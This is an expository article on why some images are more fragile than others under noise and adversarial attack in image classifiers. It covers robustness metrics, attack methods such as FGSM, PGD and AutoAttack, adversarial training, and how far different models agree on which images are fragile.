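# Why some images are easier to corrupt than others: per-example robustness in image classifiers

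## What image perturbations are and how classifier robustness is scored

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, ship or truck. Its robustness is how reliably it still gives the right class after the image changes in a way that shouldn't matter. The change may be sensor noise, fog, file compression or a faint pattern computed by an attacker. Researchers usually report robustness as a single percentage for a model on a dataset, but individual images vary greatly. Some keep their predicted label under heavy noise and under attack, while others lose it after a very small change. Researchers who study per-example robustness measure these differences, check whether different models share them, and look for their causes.

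### Classifiers, training sets and test sets

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. From that list it computes a score for every class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this as $\arg\max_k g_k(x)$, where $g_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for image $x$. The prediction depends only on which score is highest, so a picture of a cat is classified correctly whether its "cat" score is slightly or far above the next highest score. However, the prediction is usually easier to change when the gap is small.

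Researchers train a network on a training set, a collection of images with known labels. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the right class's probability. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set, which contains images not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images the network classifies correctly.

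Robustness research often uses three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each class has 1,000 test images. With three colour values per pixel, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same format and number of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. The most widely used subset of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

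### Common corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A perturbation is any change to an image that should leave its correct label the same. Common corruptions are perturbations that are not aimed at a particular model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) collected 15 types, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, pixelation, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness and contrast. Each was applied at five severities to ImageNet's validation images. The resulting test, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of each image.

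An adversarial perturbation is a small change that somebody computes to make a given model err. (It alters the input to a finished model, which Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, call evasion. Poisoning, where the attacker plants bad data in the training set, is a different subject.)

Hendrycks and Dietterich put the two kinds of robustness side by side:

$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

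$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that the images come from. Corruption robustness measures how often the classifier is still right on average over corruptions $c$, each ideally drawn about as often as it occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness measures how often it is right under the worst added change $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$. As written, the adversarial formula allows only one $\delta$ for the whole dataset, because the minimum is outside the probability. In practice the attacker picks a new $\delta$ for each image, which is a harsher test.

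Some corruptions in ImageNet-C do more damage than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a model's errors on each type with those of AlexNet, an older network. For each type, they add up the model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a standard network, scores 76.7. ResNet-50's scores on individual types range from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a widely used leaderboard, instead uses plain accuracy averaged over types and severities.

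### The perturbation budget

The budget for an adversarial perturbation, often written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change allowed. Digital images typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the full range, so a 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255, about 1.6%, for ImageNet.

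Limits of this kind, called $\ell_\infty$ limits, cap the largest change to any single value. The main alternative, $\ell_2$, caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The usual $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it to move one value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move all 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps of 1/255 each. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values move by 8 steps at once.

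In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why changes of 3% can matter so much, starting with the simplest possible score, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose there are $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$. If the attacker shifts each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift raises the score, and the total rise is $\epsilon m n$. With $n$ = 3,072, $m$ = 0.01 and $\epsilon$ = 8/255, this is about 0.96. If the directions are random instead, the shifts mostly cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical change is then $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. This is also why a classifier can still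 label an image correctly after random noise is added, but mislabel it after an attack of the same size.

Both benchmarks assume that the original label still fits the perturbed image, which is mostly true. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack, the standard battery of attacks, had altered to fool their best model. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images, even when the perturbations stay within 8/255. Some of the errors counted against a model may therefore be on images whose correct label has changed.

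### How attacks find a perturbation

Most attacks run training in reverse. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attack leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. It computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction that raises the loss, and moves each value by the full budget in that direction:

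$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step overshoots. It usually finds perturbations that a single step misses.

Even PGD can fail to find a perturbation that fools the model when one exists. Croce and Hein traced some of these failures to its fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a model is extremely confident, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a row, each only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the third looks for the smallest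 perturbation that causes a misclassification, and the last, Square Attack, needs no gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but two models, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

The episode matters for judging single images as well as for ranking classifiers. A successful attack proves that the classifier's label for an image can be changed, but an attack may fail either because the image is robust or because the attack is weak. The number of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the number that are robust.

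### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Ordinary training gives almost no protection against adversarial perturbations. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested a standard network that classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarially perturbed versions of its training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem. For a training set of $M$ images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget it comes to

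$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ within the budget that most raises the loss on each image $x_i$. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with a few steps of PGD (ten is common), update the parameters on the perturbed images, and repeat. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten steps, each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

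Training on images with random noise is no substitute for adversarial training. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM fooled an ordinarily trained network on 89.4% of images. The rate was 86.2% after training on images with every pixel value randomly shifted up or down, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

Progress since then has been slow. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks in 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the RobustBench models, reports a record of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, set by applying the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) to an already trained network. The same method gave 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and, at the smaller budget of 4/255, 62.12% on ImageNet. These are the best results. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the survey average 87.49% clean accuracy and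 53.44% robust accuracy, and their clean average is about 7.6 points below what ordinary training achieves with the same or closely related architectures.

Adversarial training can make a model less robust if it continues too long, whereas longer training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that past a certain point the model keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. They named this robust overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy against PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates), and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the model. Researchers still disagree about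 the causes, which may include hard training images.

### A yes or no for every image

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For a test set of $N$ images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if $f(x_i+\delta) = y_i$ for every allowed $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. In practice $r_i$ is 1 when the strongest attack tried has failed. Either way, each image contributes a bare yes or no.

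The record holder on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which means that 7,528 of the 10,000 test images pass and 2,472 fail. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, so about 640 of the failures were wrong before any attack. The other 1,830 or so are fragile images, which the model gets right until somebody perturbs them. Fragility is relative to the model, the ten labels and the kind of perturbation, so the list might be different with another network or with fog instead of an attack.

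The score doesn't show which images a model fails on. Two models that score 75% could fail on the same quarter of the test set or on two quarters that barely overlap. The score also doesn't distinguish an image whose prediction flips at 1/255 from one whose prediction flips only at 7/255, since both count as zero. Measures for single images exist and recover this information. Averages over corruptions also hide differences between images. An accuracy of 80% over the 75 versions in ImageNet-C could mean that every image is misclassified in 15 versions, or that a fifth of the images are misclassified in all of them.

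Some images may fail where others pass because they have wrong labels or are so unclear that people struggle with them too. The structure of the classes might also matter, since a cat looks more like a dog than like a ship and may need only a small change to be classified as a dog. The model and its training set could also be the limit, if the network is too small or the examples are too few for it to learn a boundary that is far from every image.

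## How to measure the robustness of a single image

Researchers measure an image's robustness by the smallest change that flips the model's prediction, how often random noise flips it, or how easily models learn the image during training. These measures allow finer comparisons than pass or fail. They overlap, but an image can score well on one and badly on another.

### Minimum perturbation

The minimum perturbation of an image $x$ is the size of the smallest change that flips its prediction:

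$$d(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_p : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\}$$

The subscript $p$ indicates how size is measured, such as by $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$. Each CIFAR image can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. The classifier divides this space among the classes, and $d(x)$ is the distance from the image to the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls this distance the input margin. A correctly classified image is robust at a budget of 8/255 if its distance is larger than 8/255, so the distance determines whether the image passes or fails at any budget.

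Papers differ on what counts as a flip. The formula above compares the new prediction with the old one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compare the new prediction with the correct label instead, so every image the model already misclassifies has a minimum perturbation of zero. Under the formula above, the same image can have a large minimum perturbation, because a wrong prediction may be as hard to change as a correct one.

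Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, turn the distance into categories. For a model $k$, an image is attackable if $d_k(x) < \epsilon_a$ and robust if $d_k(x) > \epsilon_r$. They use two thresholds because people differ on how large a change has to be before they notice it, and images in between belong to neither group. After looking at how the distances were spread, they set $\epsilon_a$ = 0.05 and $\epsilon_r$ = 0.39. An image is universally attackable if it is attackable for every model in a chosen set $\mathcal{M}$:

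$$A^{(\mathcal{M})}(x) = \bigcap_{k \in \mathcal{M}} A_k(x)$$

Universally robust images are defined the same way. Adding a model to the set can remove images from either group but cannot add any.

The thresholds depend on the attack used to measure the distances. Raina and Gales used FGSM, a one-step attack, on ordinarily trained networks. The ordinarily trained network that Salvatore and colleagues tested misclassified every CIFAR-10 image under AutoAttack at 8/255, or about 0.03, so an attack that strong would probably leave no robust images at a threshold of 0.39. Raina and Gales argue that a change of attack requires only new thresholds, because FGSM and the stronger PGD rank the images in almost the same order. That supports the ranking, but it doesn't justify calling images above the FGSM threshold robust.

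### Bounds from attacks and verifiers

Nobody can compute $d(x)$ exactly for a large network. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that even checking whether one image keeps its label under every perturbation within a given budget is intractable in general. Researchers therefore bound the distance from above and below.

Attacks give the upper bound. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, not for any perturbation within a fixed budget. Whatever it finds does change the label, so the true minimum can't be larger. Scionis and colleagues note that different attacks, or one attack with different settings, may return different distances for the same image. They run a pool $\mathcal{A}$ of attacks and keep the shortest distance for each image:

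$$\hat{d}(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x) \ \ge\ d(x)$$

A larger pool can only tighten the estimate, but it never proves that no shorter perturbation exists. The remaining error may differ between images, which could distort comparisons between them.

A verifier gives the lower bound by proving that no perturbation of a kind fixed in advance, up to a certain size, changes the prediction. *FocusBranch* (2026), for example, deals with perturbations that alter at most a given number of pixels, and a successful proof covers every choice of those pixels. If a verifier finds no proof, the image may still be robust. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes complete verifiers, which answer "no" only when a label-changing perturbation exists, from incomplete ones, which may also answer "no" when there is none.

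Verification is also limited by time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test in which a verifier had 20 minutes to certify each of 100 correctly classified images against shear, a slanting distortion. It certified 76 images at a strength of 0.1 but only 4 at 0.2. Some of the other 96 may well be robust at 0.2, but proving it would have taken longer than 20 minutes. According to Baluta and colleagues, verifiers often time out or return no conclusion on large networks, which leaves only the upper bound from attacks.

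Robustness can also be estimated without a search from the logit margin, the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores, which takes a single run of the model. Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the margin puts images in the same order as their distance from the boundary. They estimated the distances of all 10,000 test images with FAB, the minimum-perturbation attack in AutoAttack, and found correlations of up to 0.86 for adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two of the models had much weaker correlations, so the margin needs checking for each new model. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that distances may mean little in a model with no robust accuracy, where every image lies close to the boundary.

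### Average-case robustness

Suppose that 99% of the small changes around image A leave its prediction alone, but only 1% of those around image B do. Some change within the budget flips each of them, so both fail the usual test, although B is much easier to upset. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, use this contrast to argue for a second measure, the probability that the prediction survives random noise:

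$$p_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{P}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big(f(x+\eta) = f(x)\big)$$

The noise $\eta$ adds an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each colour value.

The direct way to estimate $p_\sigma(x)$ is to classify $K$ noisy copies of the image and count how many keep the original label. This Monte Carlo method works for any classifier and any noise one can generate, but it is slow. The typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so one more decimal place requires a hundred times as many copies. Han and colleagues found that the estimate for a CIFAR-10 network settled after about 10,000 copies per image. On a graphics processor, 50 images took them almost 20 minutes. At that rate, the whole CIFAR-10 test set would take about 66 hours for a single noise level.

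For a linear model, no sampling is necessary. Each score is then a weighted sum of the colour values plus a constant, and the boundary between two classes is flat. With two classes, let $h(x)$ be the score margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the other's. Its gradient $\nabla h$ is the same everywhere, and the length of the gradient is the rate at which the margin falls as the image moves straight towards the boundary. Both measures then have exact formulas:

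$$d(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\|\nabla h\|_2}, \qquad p_\sigma(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h(x)}{\sigma\|\nabla h\|_2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(x)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Suppose the gradient has length 4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. Two images with score margins of 2 and 0.5 come out as follows:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
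|---|---|---|
| Score margin $h(x)$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the boundary ($\ell_2$) | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 |
| Distance divided by $\sigma$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Predictions unchanged by noise | 97.7% | 69.1% |

Image 1 is more robust on both measures. In a two-class linear model, the two measures always rank images in the same order, because $p_\sigma$ depends on the image only through $d$.

The distances depend on how one measures the size of a perturbation. For $\ell_\infty$, the formula divides the margin by the sum of the gradient's absolute entries instead of its Euclidean length. If the gradient is spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, that sum is about 222, and the distances become 2.3/255 and 0.6/255. Both images would fail at the usual budget of 8/255, even though one keeps its label under nearly 98% of noise samples.

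With more than two classes, there is a boundary for every class that the model could predict instead. Let $t$ be the predicted class and $h_k(x) = g_t(x) - g_k(x)$ the margin over class $k$. Han and colleagues' exact formula for linear models is

$$p_\sigma(x) = \Phi_\Sigma\!\left(\frac{h_k(x)}{\sigma\|\nabla h_k\|_2}\ \text{for all } k \neq t\right)$$

$\Phi_\Sigma$ is the probability that correlated normal variables are all below the listed values. The correlation between two of them is the cosine of the angle between the corresponding gradients, so the formula doesn't double-count noise that crosses two boundaries at once.

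Under random noise, the number of nearby boundaries matters as well as the distance to the nearest one. Suppose an image has nine boundaries at right angles to one another, each at a distance of 0.5. With the same noise as before, its prediction stays the same with probability $0.977^9$, or about 81%. For another image with a single boundary at 0.4 and all the others far away, the probability is about 95%. An attacker needs a smaller change to flip the second image's prediction, but random noise flips it less often.

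### When the boundary curves

The boundaries of a neural network are not flat. Han and colleagues' Taylor estimator treats them as if they were, by putting the network's margins and gradients at the image itself into the linear formula. It processed the same 50 images in 2 seconds. For boundaries that curve like a quadratic function, they bound its error. With two classes the bound is

$$|p_\sigma - p_\sigma^{\text{Taylor}}| \le k\,\sigma\,\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\|u\|_2}$$

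where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature, $u$ the linear part of the slope and $k$ a small constant. (In this bound, $\sigma$ is the length of the whole noise pattern, not the standard deviation for each colour value.) The estimate is therefore good when the noise is weak or the boundary nearly flat, and it was accurate up to higher noise levels on networks trained to be robust, whose boundaries are flatter.

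The Taylor estimator can be badly wrong in extreme cases. Suppose a class occupies a ball of radius 5 in 3,072 dimensions, and an image lies 0.1 from the centre, so the nearest boundary is 4.9 away. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a total length of about $0.25\sqrt{3072} \approx 13.9$, so practically every noisy copy lands outside the ball, and the true average-case robustness is almost 0. The Taylor estimator gives almost 100%, because the margin hardly slopes near the centre, which makes the boundary seem very far away.

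Han and colleagues' other estimator, MMSE (for minimum mean squared error), averages the margins and gradients over a few noisy copies of the image before applying the linear formula. Five copies were enough, and the 50 images took 6 seconds. Its error bound uses the strongest curvature minus the average curvature, instead of the strongest curvature alone, so curvature that is equal in all directions adds nothing to the bound. In the ball example, the MMSE estimate is correctly close to 0. Han and colleagues also tried using the probability that the model gives to its prediction. This was the least accurate estimator, which isn't surprising, since a model's confidence in a clean image doesn't depend on the noise one plans to add.

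### Why an image can survive noise and still be fragile

In the worked example, noise of length 13.9 left image 1's label unchanged 97.7% of the time, even though the boundary was only 0.5 away. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, random shifts mostly cancel in the one direction that counts. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove a general version of this. Take an image at distance $\epsilon$ from a flat boundary, and draw random perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around it, in $n$ dimensions. Then

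$$\mathbb{P}(\text{label changes}) \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

The probability that a random perturbation changes the classifier's prediction falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, $n$. For a CIFAR image and random perturbations up to ten times as long as the smallest adversarial one, it is at most about 1 in 10 million. Noise becomes a serious threat only when it is roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, and $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55 for CIFAR.

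Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks, training one on each of many pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and attacking every image. For the median pair, the attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. Only 2.6% of these images changed label under any of 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as long as the smallest successful attack. At ten times the length, 41% did. On ImageNet, where pictures have about 49 times as many colour values, images resisted random perturbations even more. Attacks on a standard ResNet-50 succeeded on 94.2% of images, but only 2.5% of those changed label under any of 2,000 random perturbations at ten times the length.

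If the boundaries were flat, far fewer than 41% of the images would have flipped. So either the real boundaries curve towards many of the images, or the attack missed shorter perturbations and the noise was more than ten times as long as the true minimum. An image was counted if its label flipped in just one of the 2,000 trials, so many of the 41% could have an average-case robustness above 99%. An image whose label never flips in 2,000 trials very probably has a flip rate below 0.15%, but it could be almost any distance from the boundary.

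The disagreement can also go the other way. The image in the ball is almost ten times as far from the boundary as image 1, yet noise nearly always changes its label. Baluta and colleagues illustrate a similar case, in which one classifier's nearest boundary is further from an image than another's, but the first classifier mislabels a larger share of the surrounding area. But in practice, they found that the two kinds of measure usually go together. For each image, they looked for the largest perturbation size at which only a tiny share of random perturbations change the label, and this size correlated strongly with the distances that attacks found.

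The right measure depends on where the perturbations come from. An attacker will look for the nearest decision boundary, so the minimum perturbation is the right measure for security. Noise from a camera sensor isn't chosen to cause errors, so the average case is more relevant there, provided that the simulated noise resembles the real noise.

### Measures taken during training

Other measures use a model's outputs during training. They compare these outputs with the dataset label rather than with the model's own prediction on the uncorrupted image, so a mislabeled image will usually score as hard even if the model classifies it sensibly.

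Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, measure learning stability. During adversarial training, they check after each epoch (one pass through the training set) whether the model classifies the perturbed image correctly. Learning stability is the share of the $T$ epochs in which it does:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : f_t(x+\delta) = y\}\big|$$

An image's learning stability is the fraction of training epochs in which the model classifies it correctly, so an image that the model gets right in 40 of 160 epochs scores 0.25. The scores depend on how long training lasts, because a model eventually fits nearly all its training images. The ranking changes less, so Dong and colleagues use ranks averaged over ten runs. Ten runs of 160 epochs give only about 1,600 different values for 50,000 images, which leaves many ties. Images with low learning stability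 also tended to have small minimum perturbations, which is the main reason to treat learning stability as a measure of robustness.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, use the loss instead of a right or wrong answer. They average the loss on the perturbed image over all epochs, which gives $\bar{L}(x)$, and compare it with that of a randomly chosen image $\tilde{x}$ from the same set:

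$$q(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(\bar{L}(x) < \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

This score is called the difficulty of an image, but 0 marks the hardest image and 1 the easiest. An image with a lower average loss than 45,000 of 50,000 images scores about 0.9. Because the score is a rank, it doesn't measure how hard the dataset is overall, and adding harder images would raise the other images' scores.

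The error-vector norm, or EL2N, needs only the early part of training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as

$$\text{EL2N}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|p_t(x) - y\|_2$$

where $p_t(x)$ lists the class probabilities after $t$ epochs, and $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its length is 0.37. A model that is certain of a wrong class gives the maximum, $\sqrt{2}$ or about 1.41.

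Paul and colleagues derived EL2N as an approximation of the size of the gradient that an image contributes to training. That size limits how much removing the image could change, in a single step, what the model learns about other images. EL2N can be computed from predictions that a training run can log anyway, while the gradient itself takes an extra pass over the data in every epoch used for scoring (*Coresets from Trajectories*, 2025). EL2N is an expectation over training runs, which Paul and colleagues estimate by averaging ten runs because scores from a single network worked less well.

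The consistency score, or C-score, depends on how much training data models need before they classify an image correctly without having seen it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, define it in two steps:

$$C_m(x,y) = \mathbb{P}\big(f(x;\, D_m \setminus \{(x,y)\}) = y\big), \qquad C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[C_m(x,y)\big]$$

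$D_m$ is a random training set of size $m$, from which they leave out the image in question. An image that resembles many others in its class scores close to 1, because even a small training set is enough. Ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled images score close to 0. The cost is enormous. Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each subset size from 10% to 90% of the data, and on ImageNet they settled for a single size, 70%. They found that the speed at which a model learns an image correlates very well with the C-score, and measuring that takes only one training run. (The memorization value, which is the drop in accuracy on an image when it leaves the training set, comes from similar experiments.)

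EL2N and the C-score measure how hard a clean image is to learn, since they involve no perturbation. A hard image may also be fragile, but neither score measures fragility. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared many scores of this type in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* and found that they are also noisy from one run to the next, although they mostly reflect a single common notion of difficulty.

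### What it means to call robustness a property of the image

Paul and colleagues conclude that the EL2N ranking is "a property of the dataset", not of a particular network. Liu and colleagues treat their rank as intrinsic to the image for a given attack. Han and colleagues instead call robustness "a joint property of both the model and the data point".

Taken literally, the claim by Han and colleagues is right. A classifier that labels every image a cat has no decision boundary, so no perturbation will flip any image. For any given image, another classifier could have a boundary right next to it. So if the set $\mathcal{M}$ contained every possible classifier, no image would be universally attackable or universally robust. Claims about images only make sense for a restricted set of models, such as accurate networks trained in the usual ways on CIFAR-10.

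An image's measured robustness also depends on the labels. Merging "cat" and "dog" into "pet" in a trained classifier removes the boundary between them. The minimum perturbation of a cat picture then grows or stays the same, even though neither the picture nor the network has changed.

A more careful claim fixes the training set, the labels and the kind of perturbation, and lets the model vary. Let $r_f(x)$ be the rank of image $x$ under model $f$. The variance of the ranks over all images and models splits into two parts:

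$$\mathrm{Var}\big(r_f(x)\big) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_f[r_f(x)]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}_f[r_f(x)]\big)$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}_x(\mathbb{E}_f[r_f(x)])$ measures differences between images that persist across models, and the other term measures how differently models rank the same image. The larger the first term is relative to the second, the more robustness is a property of the image, and experiments can measure both.

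Liu and colleagues measured the average absolute difference between an image's ranks in two settings. For unrelated rankings, this would be 1/3 (Liu and colleagues give 0.375). Under PGD, the ranks from an 18-layer network and a wider 34-layer one differed by only 0.03, not much more than the 0.02 between two runs of the same network. Changing the kind of perturbation affected the ranks much more. Ranks on clean images and on images attacked with PGD differed by 0.17. The difference between clean test images and the same images with altered contrast was 0.32, almost as large as for unrelated rankings.

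We can reasonably call a CIFAR-10 image hard under PGD without naming the network, but not hard under perturbations in general. Even the claim about PGD is less certain than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues compared two closely related networks, and Kwok and colleagues found some images whose difficulty depends strongly on the architecture. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that the image itself is the cause, because the models learned from the same training set and may share its gaps.

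## How far different models agree on which images are fragile

If fragility is a property of the image, the same images should be fragile for independently trained networks. Liu and colleagues tested two related networks. Researchers have also compared networks with very different designs, and networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The order of images from fragile to robust is mostly the same across networks, but the size of perturbation that an image withstands can vary a lot.

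### Errors on unperturbed images

The broadest comparison involves no perturbations. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate or the seed. They compared the networks by error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

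Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Meding and colleagues found values of around 0.7 whatever they changed. The networks were about 69% accurate, so chance agreement would be 57%, and a $\kappa$ of 0.7 corresponds to agreement on about 87% of images. Changing the architecture affected agreement hardly more than allowing random variation in the graphics processor's arithmetic.

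All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the validation images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If every image were equally hard and the errors were unrelated, all 13 would be right on less than 1% of images and all wrong on practically none. Meding and colleagues then repeated the count with 11 far more varied models, including a vision transformer, an adversarially trained network and CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. They classed 46.0% of the images as "trivial" and 11.5% as "impossible". (These names are slightly too strong, because the definitions allow one model to differ from the rest.)

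On the other 42.5% of images, agreement was much lower, and close to zero for many pairs of models. Part of this drop comes from the selection, since Meding and colleagues had removed the images on which the models agreed. This would leave only disagreements if there were two models, but the effect is smaller with 11 or 13, and pairs of models could still have agreed on the remaining images. So the high overall agreement comes mainly from the easiest and hardest images.

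People can partly tell trivial images from impossible ones. Meding and colleagues showed volunteers one of each side by side and asked which was easier for a network. The volunteers were right 81.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a follow-up experiment, the networks correctly classified 61% of the images whose objects people judged to be normally presented, but only 34% of those judged very odd.

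These results are about errors, which are different from fragility. An impossible image isn't fragile in the sense used here, because it has no correct prediction to lose. A model's prediction on a trivial image may still change under a tiny perturbation.

### Images that resist attack on several networks

Most easy images are fragile. Pestana, Liu and colleagues downloaded about a million recent Flickr photographs, 1,000 for each ImageNet class, for *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They kept the 434,337 that three ordinarily trained networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) all classified correctly. They attacked each image on each network with PGD at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Only 15,554 images, or 3.6%, kept their label on all three networks.

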